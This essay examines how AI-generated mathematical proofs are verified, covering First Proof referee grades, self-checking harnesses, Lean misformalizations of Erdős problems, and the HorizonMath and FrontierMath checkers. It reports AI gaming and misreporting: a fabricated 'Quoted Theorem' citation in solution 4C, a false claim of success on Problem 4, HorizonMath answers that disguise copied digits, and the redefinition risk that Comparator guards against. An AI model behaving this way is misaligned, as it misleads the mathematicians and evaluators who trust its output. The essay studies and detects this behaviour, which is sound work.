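Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them that a solution with a mathematical error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident enough in a mathematician in the area being able to fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

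| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

First Proof counted the top two grades as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, or 44%. The share would have been 51% if major revisions had also counted, and 13% if only flawless solutions had counted. A verifier's measured error rates would change with the passing grade, even if the referees' grades stayed the same.

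The middle grades also mix different faults. Some solutions needed minor revisions because they failed to credit earlier work, which doesn't affect whether the argument is valid. Others had a real but easily repaired mathematical error. First Proof distinguishes the two in its table of the referees' grades, so a tester could count the solutions with real errors separately. This matters for a verifier such as Lean, which would reject a proof with even a small error but not one that only lacks a citation.

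Problem 3 was unusual because even its authors had only a partial answer. It asks for which probabilities a certain inequality about weighted sums of coin flips always holds. The authors could prove the inequality for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶ but suspect that it might hold up to 1/3. The referees passed an AI-written solution that settled other cases, including one family that appeared to be new. For this problem, "correct" had to mean something like "a valid and worthwhile contribution", and a verifier that required a full answer would have had good reason to disagree with the panel.

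### Blinding and independence

Hiding the systems' names prevents a referee from favouring a particular company, but all the referees knew they were reading AI-written work. They also read several solutions to the same problem, so an opinion formed on one could easily carry over to the next. One referee wrote "as I wrote in my review of another, similar, AI solution".

In a narrow field, the referees best able to check a proof may also lack independence, because they may know the problem's author or be the author. On Problem 2, about Möbius bands, one referee complained that a solution had cited two older papers but not "mine". That paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had posed the problem. He was well qualified to check the argument, but an author who has spent years on one approach may find it harder to judge a different one impartially.

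When referees discuss a proof, one who has found an error can show it to the others, but a confident referee can also talk them out of a justified doubt. A tester could keep the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by recording every grade before the discussion and again afterwards.

### How often the referees disagreed

The editors wrote a public summary for each solution. For 24 of the 39, the summary shows whether the referees recommended the same grade, and in 22 of those they did. On Problem 1, one referee thought a solution was essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. On Problem 8, the referees debated whether a solution with a major gap needed major revisions or deserved rejection.

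Neither disagreement was about whether the solution should pass. If the 24 cases are typical, referees probably disagree about that less than 12% of the time, at 95% confidence. This limit is approximate because editors may have been more likely to mention unanimity than a small difference. Counting the disagreements in the individual reports, which are public, would give a better figure.

The referees agreed much more than one might expect from the long dispute over the abc conjecture, but many of the solutions were easy to judge. Twelve of the 22 unanimous verdicts were rejections, and some of the rejected solutions had plainly failed. Solutions near the boundary between two verdicts were harder to judge. For example, all three referees wanted major revisions to a solution of Problem 10, but one placed it "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection".

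### What the systems' own checks let through

Three of the four AI systems were harnesses, programs that prompt a chatbot for an answer and have another chatbot check it, often several times over (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The fourth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness, may have checked its work while reasoning, but no separate verifier checked the result.

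In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a harness of the same name from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. One part writes proofs and another criticises them. The critics included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The other two harnesses came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton.

If a checking stage works, the system should repair a flawed proof or report that it is incomplete. The referees therefore test the checks as well as the proofs. The table excludes five solutions that the system presented as partial.

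| System | Separate check | Offered as complete | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Yes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | Yes | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | $4,799 |
| Princeton Momus | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | $1,014 (estimated) |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | No | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |

The three harnesses offered 24 solutions as complete. Referees rejected 10 of these and wanted major revisions to two more, so exactly half passed. That is the same share as for ChatGPT without a harness. (Two of the ten are doubtful cases. On Problem 4, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the one it had been given, and Momus seemed to have noticed that its argument had gone wrong. Without them, the harnesses offered eight solutions as complete that referees rejected.)

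Momus used a different underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run, so it would be unfair to conclude that the checks were useless. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which makes them easier to compare with ChatGPT alone.

ProofCouncil passed on two problems where ChatGPT failed. The only problem where ChatGPT passed and ProofCouncil failed was the one lost to the technical fault. ProofCouncil also reported that it had not solved Problem 4, while ChatGPT reported success. A useful verifier should achieve this. But two problems are too few to show that ProofCouncil is better, and some of its advantage may have come from spending 27 times as much on writing proofs. The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed on the same number of problems.

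First Proof required a document for every problem, so a harness could have submitted a draft that its own critic had rejected. Some of the wrong submissions may therefore not be false acceptances. The logs are public, so someone could separate the two cases by looking up each critic's last verdict.

Faulty citations got past the harnesses' citation checks particularly often. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence. It cited two papers for this fact, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but it was not in the literature, and proving it would take substantial work.

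More broadly, they noticed that the AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A verifier that checks many small steps and gives them equal weight would find most of such a proof correct.

Several members of the UCLA team later built a system called Ansatz. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on the same ten problems. Ansatz's own verifier accepted full solutions to nine of them, including the three that none of the four systems had solved in June. The researchers say clearly that a model's acceptance differs from validation by experts. That caution seems wise, because referees had passed only five of the nine solutions that the team's earlier system offered as complete.

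### Two errors in the rejected proofs

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4, labelled 4C, contained the most blatant error. Larry Guth of MIT had asked for a proof that the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes must satisfy certain inequalities if a suitable map takes one onto the other without enlarging any two-dimensional area. The solution stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the same as the problem, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's earlier papers, where no such statement appears. The rest of the argument followed easily because the solution had assumed what it was supposed to prove.

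All three referees caught this error. A verifier that checked only whether each step followed from the previous ones could have missed it, because the deduction was valid. To catch it, a referee had to open the cited paper, or at least doubt that such a convenient theorem existed.

The error in 5C, ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5, was harder to see. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and an abrupt force at zero has at most one invariant measure. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that does not change over time.

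The solution was meant to prove that a known invariant measure, *μ*, is the only one. Its approach required showing that, from every starting state, the system's later behaviour gives zero probability to any set that has zero probability under *μ*. The cited result guarantees this only for almost every starting state, so it can fail for starting states in a set with zero probability under *μ*. A second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on that set, so the proof did not establish uniqueness.

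The solution had called this the "key point". The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error, but all three referees recommended rejection. ProofCouncil, using the same underlying model, solved the problem by a different and apparently new route, which the referees rated essentially flawless.

### Checking a proof when nobody has the answer

The referees had an advantage over referees of an open problem because every problem's author already had a solution, and the reports often compared the AI's argument with it.

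Knowing the right answers made some rejections easy. Momus tried to prove that the answer to Problem 1 was no, when the authors had proved that it was yes, and it also tried to prove a false statement on Problem 8. A referee could reject such proofs before finding the faulty step, but on an open problem the referee would have to find it.

Other methods the referees used would have worked just as well without a known answer. On Problem 3, they constructed a counterexample to a lemma in the UCLA system's solution. They also noticed that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. A proof that establishes a famous open conjecture as a side result is very likely wrong, and a specialist can spot such an implication without knowing how to solve the problem.

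OpenAI's May 2026 result on planar unit distances, by contrast, addressed a problem with no known solution. The problem, which Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The outside mathematicians who checked the argument could still test lemmas and open cited papers, as First Proof's referees did, but they could not use a known answer to catch a wrong conclusion or compare the difficult steps with an accepted proof.

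Even experts who check a proof carefully may miss errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier, OSVerify, and its use on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central research problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but outside experts confirmed them. One of the preprints concerned planar unit distances, though it may not be the manuscript from May.

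Experts need much less time to check a specific objection than to referee a whole paper. These checks can show that the verifier's objections are justified, but they give no information about errors the verifier missed. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived, which makes it harder to say whether OpenAI's reviewers were wrong to accept them.

### Whether correctness is always a yes-or-no matter

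The five mathematicians who judged Aletheia's solution to Erdős-1051, a problem about whether certain rapidly converging series must have irrational sums, ran into this difficulty. They debated whether the proof was rigorous enough and still split four to one in its favour.

Mathematicians who disagree about whether a step is false can usually settle the matter by examining it together. When discussion fails, they probably disagree about how much a proof may leave out, and a vote measures only how many of them accept that level of detail. A four-to-one vote in favour of a proof would be overwhelming evidence if the dissenter had simply made a mistake. If each mathematician judges a proof correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, that split is 729 times as likely for a correct proof as for a flawed one.

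One view is that a proof is still either correct or incorrect, because its prose is shorthand for a complete chain of deductions that either exists or doesn't. On this view, the five mathematicians were uncertain about a fact, and a sufficiently detailed version of the proof would settle it. First Proof's rule that bad writing can't turn a correct solution into a failure similarly treats the mathematics as separate from its presentation.

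It is hard to decide how much a reader may add to a proof. If a proof counted as correct whenever someone could complete it, then "this follows from standard arguments" would be a correct proof of every theorem that anyone could prove. There has to be a limit, and mathematicians set it differently. Under First Proof's test, revisions are minor if nobody would need to review the fixes, but this depends on who is reading. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10, even though the approach was correct.

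It seems best to separate errors from gaps, because whether a claim is false usually has a definite answer, even if it takes years to find, while the acceptability of an omitted step is partly a matter of convention. Errors also differ in severity. The 11 OpenAI preprints contained mistakes that left their main conclusions intact, whereas OSVerify found an error that broke the proof in a later AI-assisted manuscript, after three other AI reviews had found nothing. A verifier that returns only "incorrect" in both cases omits what a mathematician most needs to know, which is whether the mistake breaks the proof.

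Ansätze, the platform that Jiang and colleagues built for sharing AI-assisted mathematics, has separate review statuses for a successful check, a gap, an error, uncertainty and the absence of any review. If a lemma contains an error, the platform marks every theorem that depends on it as affected, even if the theorem's own argument passed its check. Readers can therefore accept the argument that derives a theorem from a lemma while doubting the theorem itself.

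Disputed proofs such as Erdős-1051 should probably form their own category in a test of a verifier. Counting that proof as a failure in the Aletheia sweep would have lowered the share of responses that solved the intended problem only from 13 to 12 out of 200, or from 6.5% to 6%. But in a set of ten proofs, a single disputed case would move the result by ten percentage points.

### The third batch and the cost of grading

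First Proof published the results of its third batch on 14 October 2026. *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems: GPT-6 Astra on its own, Anthropic's Siege, a new version of ProofCouncil, MerLean, and Humanize. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. The organisers again ran every system for up to 24 hours, and 30 referees met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions.

This time, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a missing citation no longer affected the verdict on the mathematics. First Proof's chart of the results shows the average score for each criterion, in bands from above 0.6 down to −0.6 or below. These averages can hide disagreement between referees. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3 have the same average as three scores of 0.5.

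First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. In June, ProofCouncil had solved six and the OpenAI model five. First Proof puts both improvements at two problems, presumably because it credits ProofCouncil with the one it lost to the technical fault. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Humanize's submissions cost about $2,000 and all had major errors, so any checks it ran on its own work did not filter out bad proofs.

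The most useful change for testing verifiers was negative scoring, which First Proof introduced so that systems would score better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, a system should submit a proof only when it estimates that the proof is more likely correct than not, so each submission also serves as the system's verdict that its proof is probably correct.

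Siege left some of the ten problems unanswered. The referees' scores for the answers it submitted can show its precision. As with Aletheia, measuring its recall would also require referees to grade any drafts it withheld, if the developers kept them.

That would take more expert time, which is now much scarcer than computing power. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Thirty referees spent two days on the second batch's 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert work per solution. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Showing that a verifier accepts no more than 1% of flawed proofs requires testing it on 300 of them, even if it accepts none. At the same rate, grading those 300 would take about 460 days of expert work.

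## Checking that the machine was given the right question

Lean can check 300 formal proofs without expert graders, but it only establishes that each one proves its formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about, as the five physicists did for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

Formalizing the accepted proof of a solved problem is a good way to test the formal statement. If the proof needs an assumption that the statement lacks, the statement is probably wrong. An open problem has no accepted proof, so people have to check its statement in other ways.

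### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, ran its system Aristotle on Erdős problem 124 in Bloom's database. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told Lean's users about the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm "that we've got the statement correct here".

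The problem starts with whole numbers 3 ≤ *d*₁ < … < *d<sub>r</sub>*, the bases, which satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{d_i-1}\ge 1$$

It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number *n* is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. In the version that Aristotle proved, the exponents start at 0:

$$n=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j\ge 0}\varepsilon_{ij}\,d_i^{\,j},\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

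In the intended version, the bases have no common factor, and the exponents start at *k*, which can be any whole number from 1 upwards:

$$n=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j\ge k}\varepsilon_{ij}\,d_i^{\,j},\qquad \gcd(d_1,\dots,d_r)=1,\quad k\ge 1$$

The difference matters because *d*⁰ = 1. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, the first version allows sums of 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and the three ones fill small gaps. For example, 5 is 4 + 1. If the exponents start at 1, the available numbers are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and no sum gives 5 or 6. The intended question is whether only finitely many numbers are missed in this way.

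The easier version follows from Brown's criterion. Sort the available numbers by size. If the first is 1, and each later number is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones, then every positive whole number is a sum of some of them. To check the second condition, let *x* be the next number in the list. For each base *d<sub>i</sub>*, the earlier powers are 1, *d<sub>i</sub>*, …, *d<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*m*−1</sup>, where the next power, *d<sub>i</sub><sup>m</sup>*, is at least *x*. Their sum is

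$$\frac{d_i^{\,m}-1}{d_i-1}\ \ge\ \frac{x-1}{d_i-1}$$

By the assumption about the bases, adding this up over all of them gives at least *x* − 1, so the condition holds. In the intended version, the smallest available number is at least 3, so the criterion fails at the first step.

Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's observation that the omission turned the problem into a consequence of Brown's criterion, which nobody had noticed before Aristotle. (Without the condition on common factors, exponents starting at 1 would make the claim plainly false, since even bases can only produce even sums. A reader of the shortened wording would therefore naturally start at 0.)

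Alexeev had described his Lean statement as a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on Bloom's website. That seems fair, because the argument above covers every positive whole number, not just large ones. The mistake was in the website's version of the question, so comparing the Lean statement with it would not have exposed the mistake.

### Correct proofs of other statements

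The Aletheia sweep produced the same kind of error on a larger scale. Of its 63 technically correct proofs, 50 missed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues traced some of these errors to words that Erdős or Bloom's website had left out or copied wrongly, but most came from ambiguous terms. The website explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation.

One such term was "convolution", an operation that combines two functions *f* and *g* on the whole numbers. Additive convolution sums *f*(*a*)*g*(*b*) over all pairs with *a* + *b* = *n*, and Dirichlet convolution sums it over all pairs with *ab* = *n*. If both functions always equal 1 and *n* is 6, the additive convolution over positive whole numbers is 5 and the Dirichlet convolution is 4. A proof of a claim about one usually doesn't prove the corresponding claim about the other.

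Another was "completeness". In one common usage, a set of numbers is complete if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct members, and strongly complete if this stays true after removing any finite number of members. The two versions of problem 124 differ in much the same way, because raising *k* removes the smallest powers.

These misreadings often, but not always, made the problem trivial. A very short solution to a question that has been open for decades is therefore a reason to reread the question. Many of the 50 errors look easy to prevent, since the developers could have given Bloom's conventions to both the generator and the verifier.

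Erdős-75 was much harder to catch. It concerns infinite graphs, which have infinitely many points, some joined by edges. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours, and an independent set is a set of points with no edges between them. The problem, as stated on the website, was to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which, for every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite piece with *n* points has an independent set of more than *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> points.

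Aletheia answered yes, using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece that needs *k* colours has at least 2 to the power 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> points. A piece with *n* points therefore needs at most about log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. The points of the most common colour form an independent set of at least *n*/(log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) points, which is more than *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> once *n* is large.

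The proof is correct, but Erdős had meant to ask for a graph that also has only ℵ₁ points. Another of the team's models produced a flawed solution to a stronger form of the listed question, in which the independent set must contain a fixed share of the *n* points. The team repaired an invalid step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, but the resulting graph had more than ℵ₁ points, so the missing condition would have ruled it out.

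The website had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. He had stated it correctly in two other papers. The team discovered this only when it consulted outside experts, after establishing that the proof was valid.

People can sometimes settle the intended question while the work is still going on. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, when it was unclear whether the proof addressed the intended version of the problem. Participants in the website's forum then agreed on a version. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and Aristotle had formalized the result by 6 January. The participants chose a version that still needed work, although a group that chooses the question after seeing a proof may be tempted to choose the version already proved.

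### How often formal statements are wrong

Writing a problem in Lean requires choosing one meaning for each word, and the answer can depend on the choice. Adamczewski and Bloom looked at the nine formal statements that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved, which came from seven Erdős problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved.

One of the others, problem 741, concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set, as *N* grows. That share may approach a limit or keep fluctuating, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version is still open.

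The number of fixes made to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, the collection those statements came from, gives some idea of how common mistakes are. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2 October 2026 the collection contained 3,604 formal statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalization. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes, one fix may cover several statements, and some mistakes are still undiscovered.

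Browning and colleagues' own dataset gives a cleaner figure. Over ten months, they wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings. Claude Fable 5 then audited the files, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again, and the researchers checked the models' findings themselves.

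| What the AI audits found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| A mistake in the formalization | 11 |
| A missing assumption in the paper itself | 7 |

22% of the statements were still wrong after careful review by people who knew both Lean and the mathematics. With only 50 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12% to 36%. The rate may be higher for difficult material, because the team started with the papers whose results were easiest to state.

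The seven missing assumptions were mostly trivial, but each omission made the published theorem false as written. For example, one paper bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 but the probability is positive, so the theorem requires ℓ to be at least 2. No human reader would be misled, but if an open conjecture had the same gap, an AI system could "disprove" it in one line.

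When an intended meaning was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors. Nobody can ask Erdős, who died in 1996.

Even a low rate of faulty statements can spoil the results of a sweep, because AI systems solve so few real open problems. Suppose that 2% of a collection's statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy, and that an AI system solves 80% of those but only 3% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it will solve 16 faulty ones and about 29 sound ones. Lean will correctly accept all 45 proofs, but over a third of them will be proofs of faulty statements.

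### Ways to check a formal statement

One method is back-translation, in which someone writes out in ordinary language what the formal statement claims, and someone else compares this with the original problem. The translator must not have seen the original, since a person who knows what the statement is supposed to mean will tend to read that meaning into it. Back-translation is good at catching missing parts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a formal statement that included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the problem, which was to determine when the two sides are equal.

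Back-translation is worse at catching mistakes that come from Lean's own conventions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero gives 0. A translator who sees *a* − *b* will probably write "*a* minus *b*" without noticing the difference. It can also miss assumptions that contradict each other, as it did for the earlier statement about Fresnel integrals.

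Testing special cases and easy consequences catches some of these mistakes. Browning and colleagues suggested this in their instructions to the AI auditors. For problem 124, a tester who knew the intended version could check in Lean whether 1 is a sum of allowed powers. It should not be, but in the formal version it is. A tester can also pick a simple result that the conjecture is known to imply and try to derive it from the formal statement. If the derivation fails, the statement may be too weak. However, a false formal statement will pass every test that involves deriving a consequence, because everything follows from a falsehood.

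Testers therefore also search for very easy proofs and disproofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for numerical counterexamples and for assumptions that nothing can satisfy. In one benchmark problem, nothing could satisfy the formal definition of a smallest period, so anything could be proved from it. They ran the programs on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Several of the versions are copies of one another and contain the same faults, so these figures are not error rates either.

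An easy disproof is harder to interpret when the problem is open. The *Annals* theorems already had accepted proofs, so any disproof pointed to a faulty formal statement, but an open conjecture may be false. In July 2026, Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had found. A tester who treated every short disproof as a sign of misformalization might have discarded it. Someone has to check by hand whether a counterexample to the formal statement also refutes the conjecture as mathematicians understand it.

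The search can also miss a faulty statement that is hard to prove. Erdős-75 as listed was not trivial, since the proof relied on a research theorem from 2020.

Finally, two people can formalize the same problem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This catches slips that only one of them made. The proof takes some work, because equivalent versions can look different. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a "perfect set". One version of a benchmark defined it as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points, and a later version used Mathlib's definition. Mathematicians switch freely between the two on paper, but in Lean someone must first prove that they are equivalent.

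This method can mislead because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Once someone has proved both versions, a proof that they are equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Comparing the definitions inside the statements is safer, for instance by proving that a set is perfect in one sense exactly when it is perfect in the other.

Two people who start from the same flawed sentence will probably both reproduce the flaw. For problems 124 and 75, the most useful check would have been to compare every paper in which Erdős posed the question, because he had stated each one correctly elsewhere.

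### Programs that check an object

The solution to each HorizonMath problem, like those in Epoch AI's set of open problems, is an object that a program can test directly. Wang, Motwani and colleagues built HorizonMath from research papers and describe it in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). All but ten of its 113 problems are unsolved.

One of the problems is to find three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid filled with the digits 0 to 9 so that each digit appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist.

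The checking program works as follows:

1. It checks that the answer consists of three 10 × 10 grids of digits.
2. It checks that every row and column of each grid contains each digit once.
3. It overlays each of the three possible pairs of grids and checks that all 100 ordered pairs appear.

Each step uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so there is little doubt about a positive result. A tester can also construct wrong answers that should fail at a particular step. For example, a tester could submit a known pair of orthogonal squares of order 10, with a copy of the first square as the third. This submission passes the first two steps but must fail the last, because a square laid over itself produces only ten different pairs of symbols.

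Other checks in HorizonMath depend on mathematics outside the program. One problem asks for a better upper bound on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains a particular pattern. The program checks that the answer meets three conditions and relies on a theorem from a 2024 paper to show that those conditions imply the bound. If that theorem were wrong, the program could check the conditions correctly and still accept a false bound.

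Most of HorizonMath's problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. The program accepts a formula if it matches the known value to 20 digits, or to fewer if fewer are known. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

$$I_0=\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

for an integral from physics, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials. The formula matches the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

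A numerical match does not prove that two numbers are equal. For example, *e*<sup>π√163</sup> agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to more than 25 significant digits but does not equal it. Wang and colleagues therefore call a formula that passes the numerical check a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

A match is also worthless if the formula was built from the digits, since a fraction with a long enough numerator can reproduce any 20 digits. Prompts therefore show at most five significant figures, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, checks each answer for rule violations such as numerical integration or a disguised copy of the digits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 50 answers that matched numerically but broke these rules, and ten that HorizonMath accepted. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro were 43 and eight.

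Without the screening, both models' scores would have been several times higher. But the screening reintroduces a language-model judge, which Wang and colleagues warn may sometimes let a loophole through or reject a legitimate formula. Domain experts therefore checked the six new results the models produced.

### How Epoch AI tested its checking programs

Epoch AI tests its checking programs on solved warm-up problems and has people and AI models review the code, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Mathematicians must also confirm a solution before Epoch AI counts it in its headline chart.

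These tests did not prevent several faults, which Epoch AI lists in its public change log:

- In June 2026, it found that the program for a problem about surfaces with many singular points could not handle one of the methods in the prompt, so it changed the prompt.
- At the end of July, it removed that problem and another about knots, because the programs would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.
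- In September, it removed a problem that asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that one small enough for the program to check existed.

All three faults could have made a program miss a correct solution. On a benchmark of open problems, this is more dangerous than accepting a wrong one because it is hard to notice. A mathematician will examine an accepted answer, but a wrongly rejected one looks like another failure on a very hard problem.

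A warm-up problem won't necessarily expose such a fault, because the solution to the open problem may be much larger than the known one or come from a method the programmer did not expect.

Some of Epoch AI's problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, and no program can test every number. Epoch AI instead runs the submitted algorithm on a set of numbers chosen because they have no known solution and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but it could still fail on a number outside the set.

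HorizonMath publishes its checking programs, so outsiders can look for bugs. Epoch AI sells access to its checking programs, and by July 2026 only OpenAI had bought access.

Both benchmarks leave out most of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, which no single object can settle. Epoch AI's problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and it warns that AI may be unusually good at such problems. The programs can confirm a solution that someone finds, such as three suitable Latin squares, but they can't confirm that none exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept.

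### The 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean for FrontierMath Erdős partly to avoid these limits. An AI system can prove or disprove each conjecture, and the same checker works for all of them. This means validating 68 formal statements instead of separate programs.

Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures. Where it offered several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one he thought represented it best. One problem did not fit the format. It asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours, and the answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. They replaced it with three conjectures, one for each number.

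An AI pipeline wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each of them for faithfulness to the original problem. He runs the Erdős problems website, so few people are better placed to judge what a question means, but reading Lean is a separate skill. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says "we are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist", and that Epoch was seeking further expert review. For the 50 statements taken from Formal Conjectures, the benchmark relies largely on the volunteers and staff who wrote and corrected them.

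The checker, Comparator, prevents an AI system from changing the question. It accepts a proof only if the statement proved, and every definition that statement depends on, match the trusted copy exactly. Otherwise, a system could redefine "prime" or "graph" so that the conjecture became trivial. If the trusted copy is wrong, Comparator will accept only proofs of the wrong statement.

GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures when Epoch AI allowed extra attempts and larger budgets. Bloom then wrote informal explanations of all five solutions, which gave him a second chance to notice whether a formal statement differed from the intended problem. For problem 1, he explained the disproof in terms of lattices, which he found more natural than the matrices in the AI's argument. Five statements are few enough to reread closely, but the other 63 are less likely to get the same attention. If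 one of them is accidentally harder than the real problem, failed attempts will seem normal and won't reveal the mistake.

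## Claimed solutions that were already in the literature

Even if a formal statement matches the intended problem exactly, someone may have proved it decades ago. Testing a verifier on open problems relies on the assumption that the problems have no known answer, which has repeatedly turned out to be false for Erdős problems.

### The ten problems of October 2025

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts how Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, found problem 339 in Bloom's database in October 2025 and thought it looked too easy to be still open. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order *r* if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most *r* of its members. The problem is whether the sums of exactly *r* distinct members of such a set must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Sawhney gave it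 to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Searching by hand would have been slow, because Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations.

On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI accurately described GPT-5 Pro's find as an existing solution. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he called the model "superhuman at literature search" and put "solved" in quotation marks because someone had solved the problem 20 years earlier.

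Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his university to work for OpenAI, then asked GPT-5 about every problem the site listed as open. Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on 11 others. When Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed on the news, he wrote instead that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all "open for decades".

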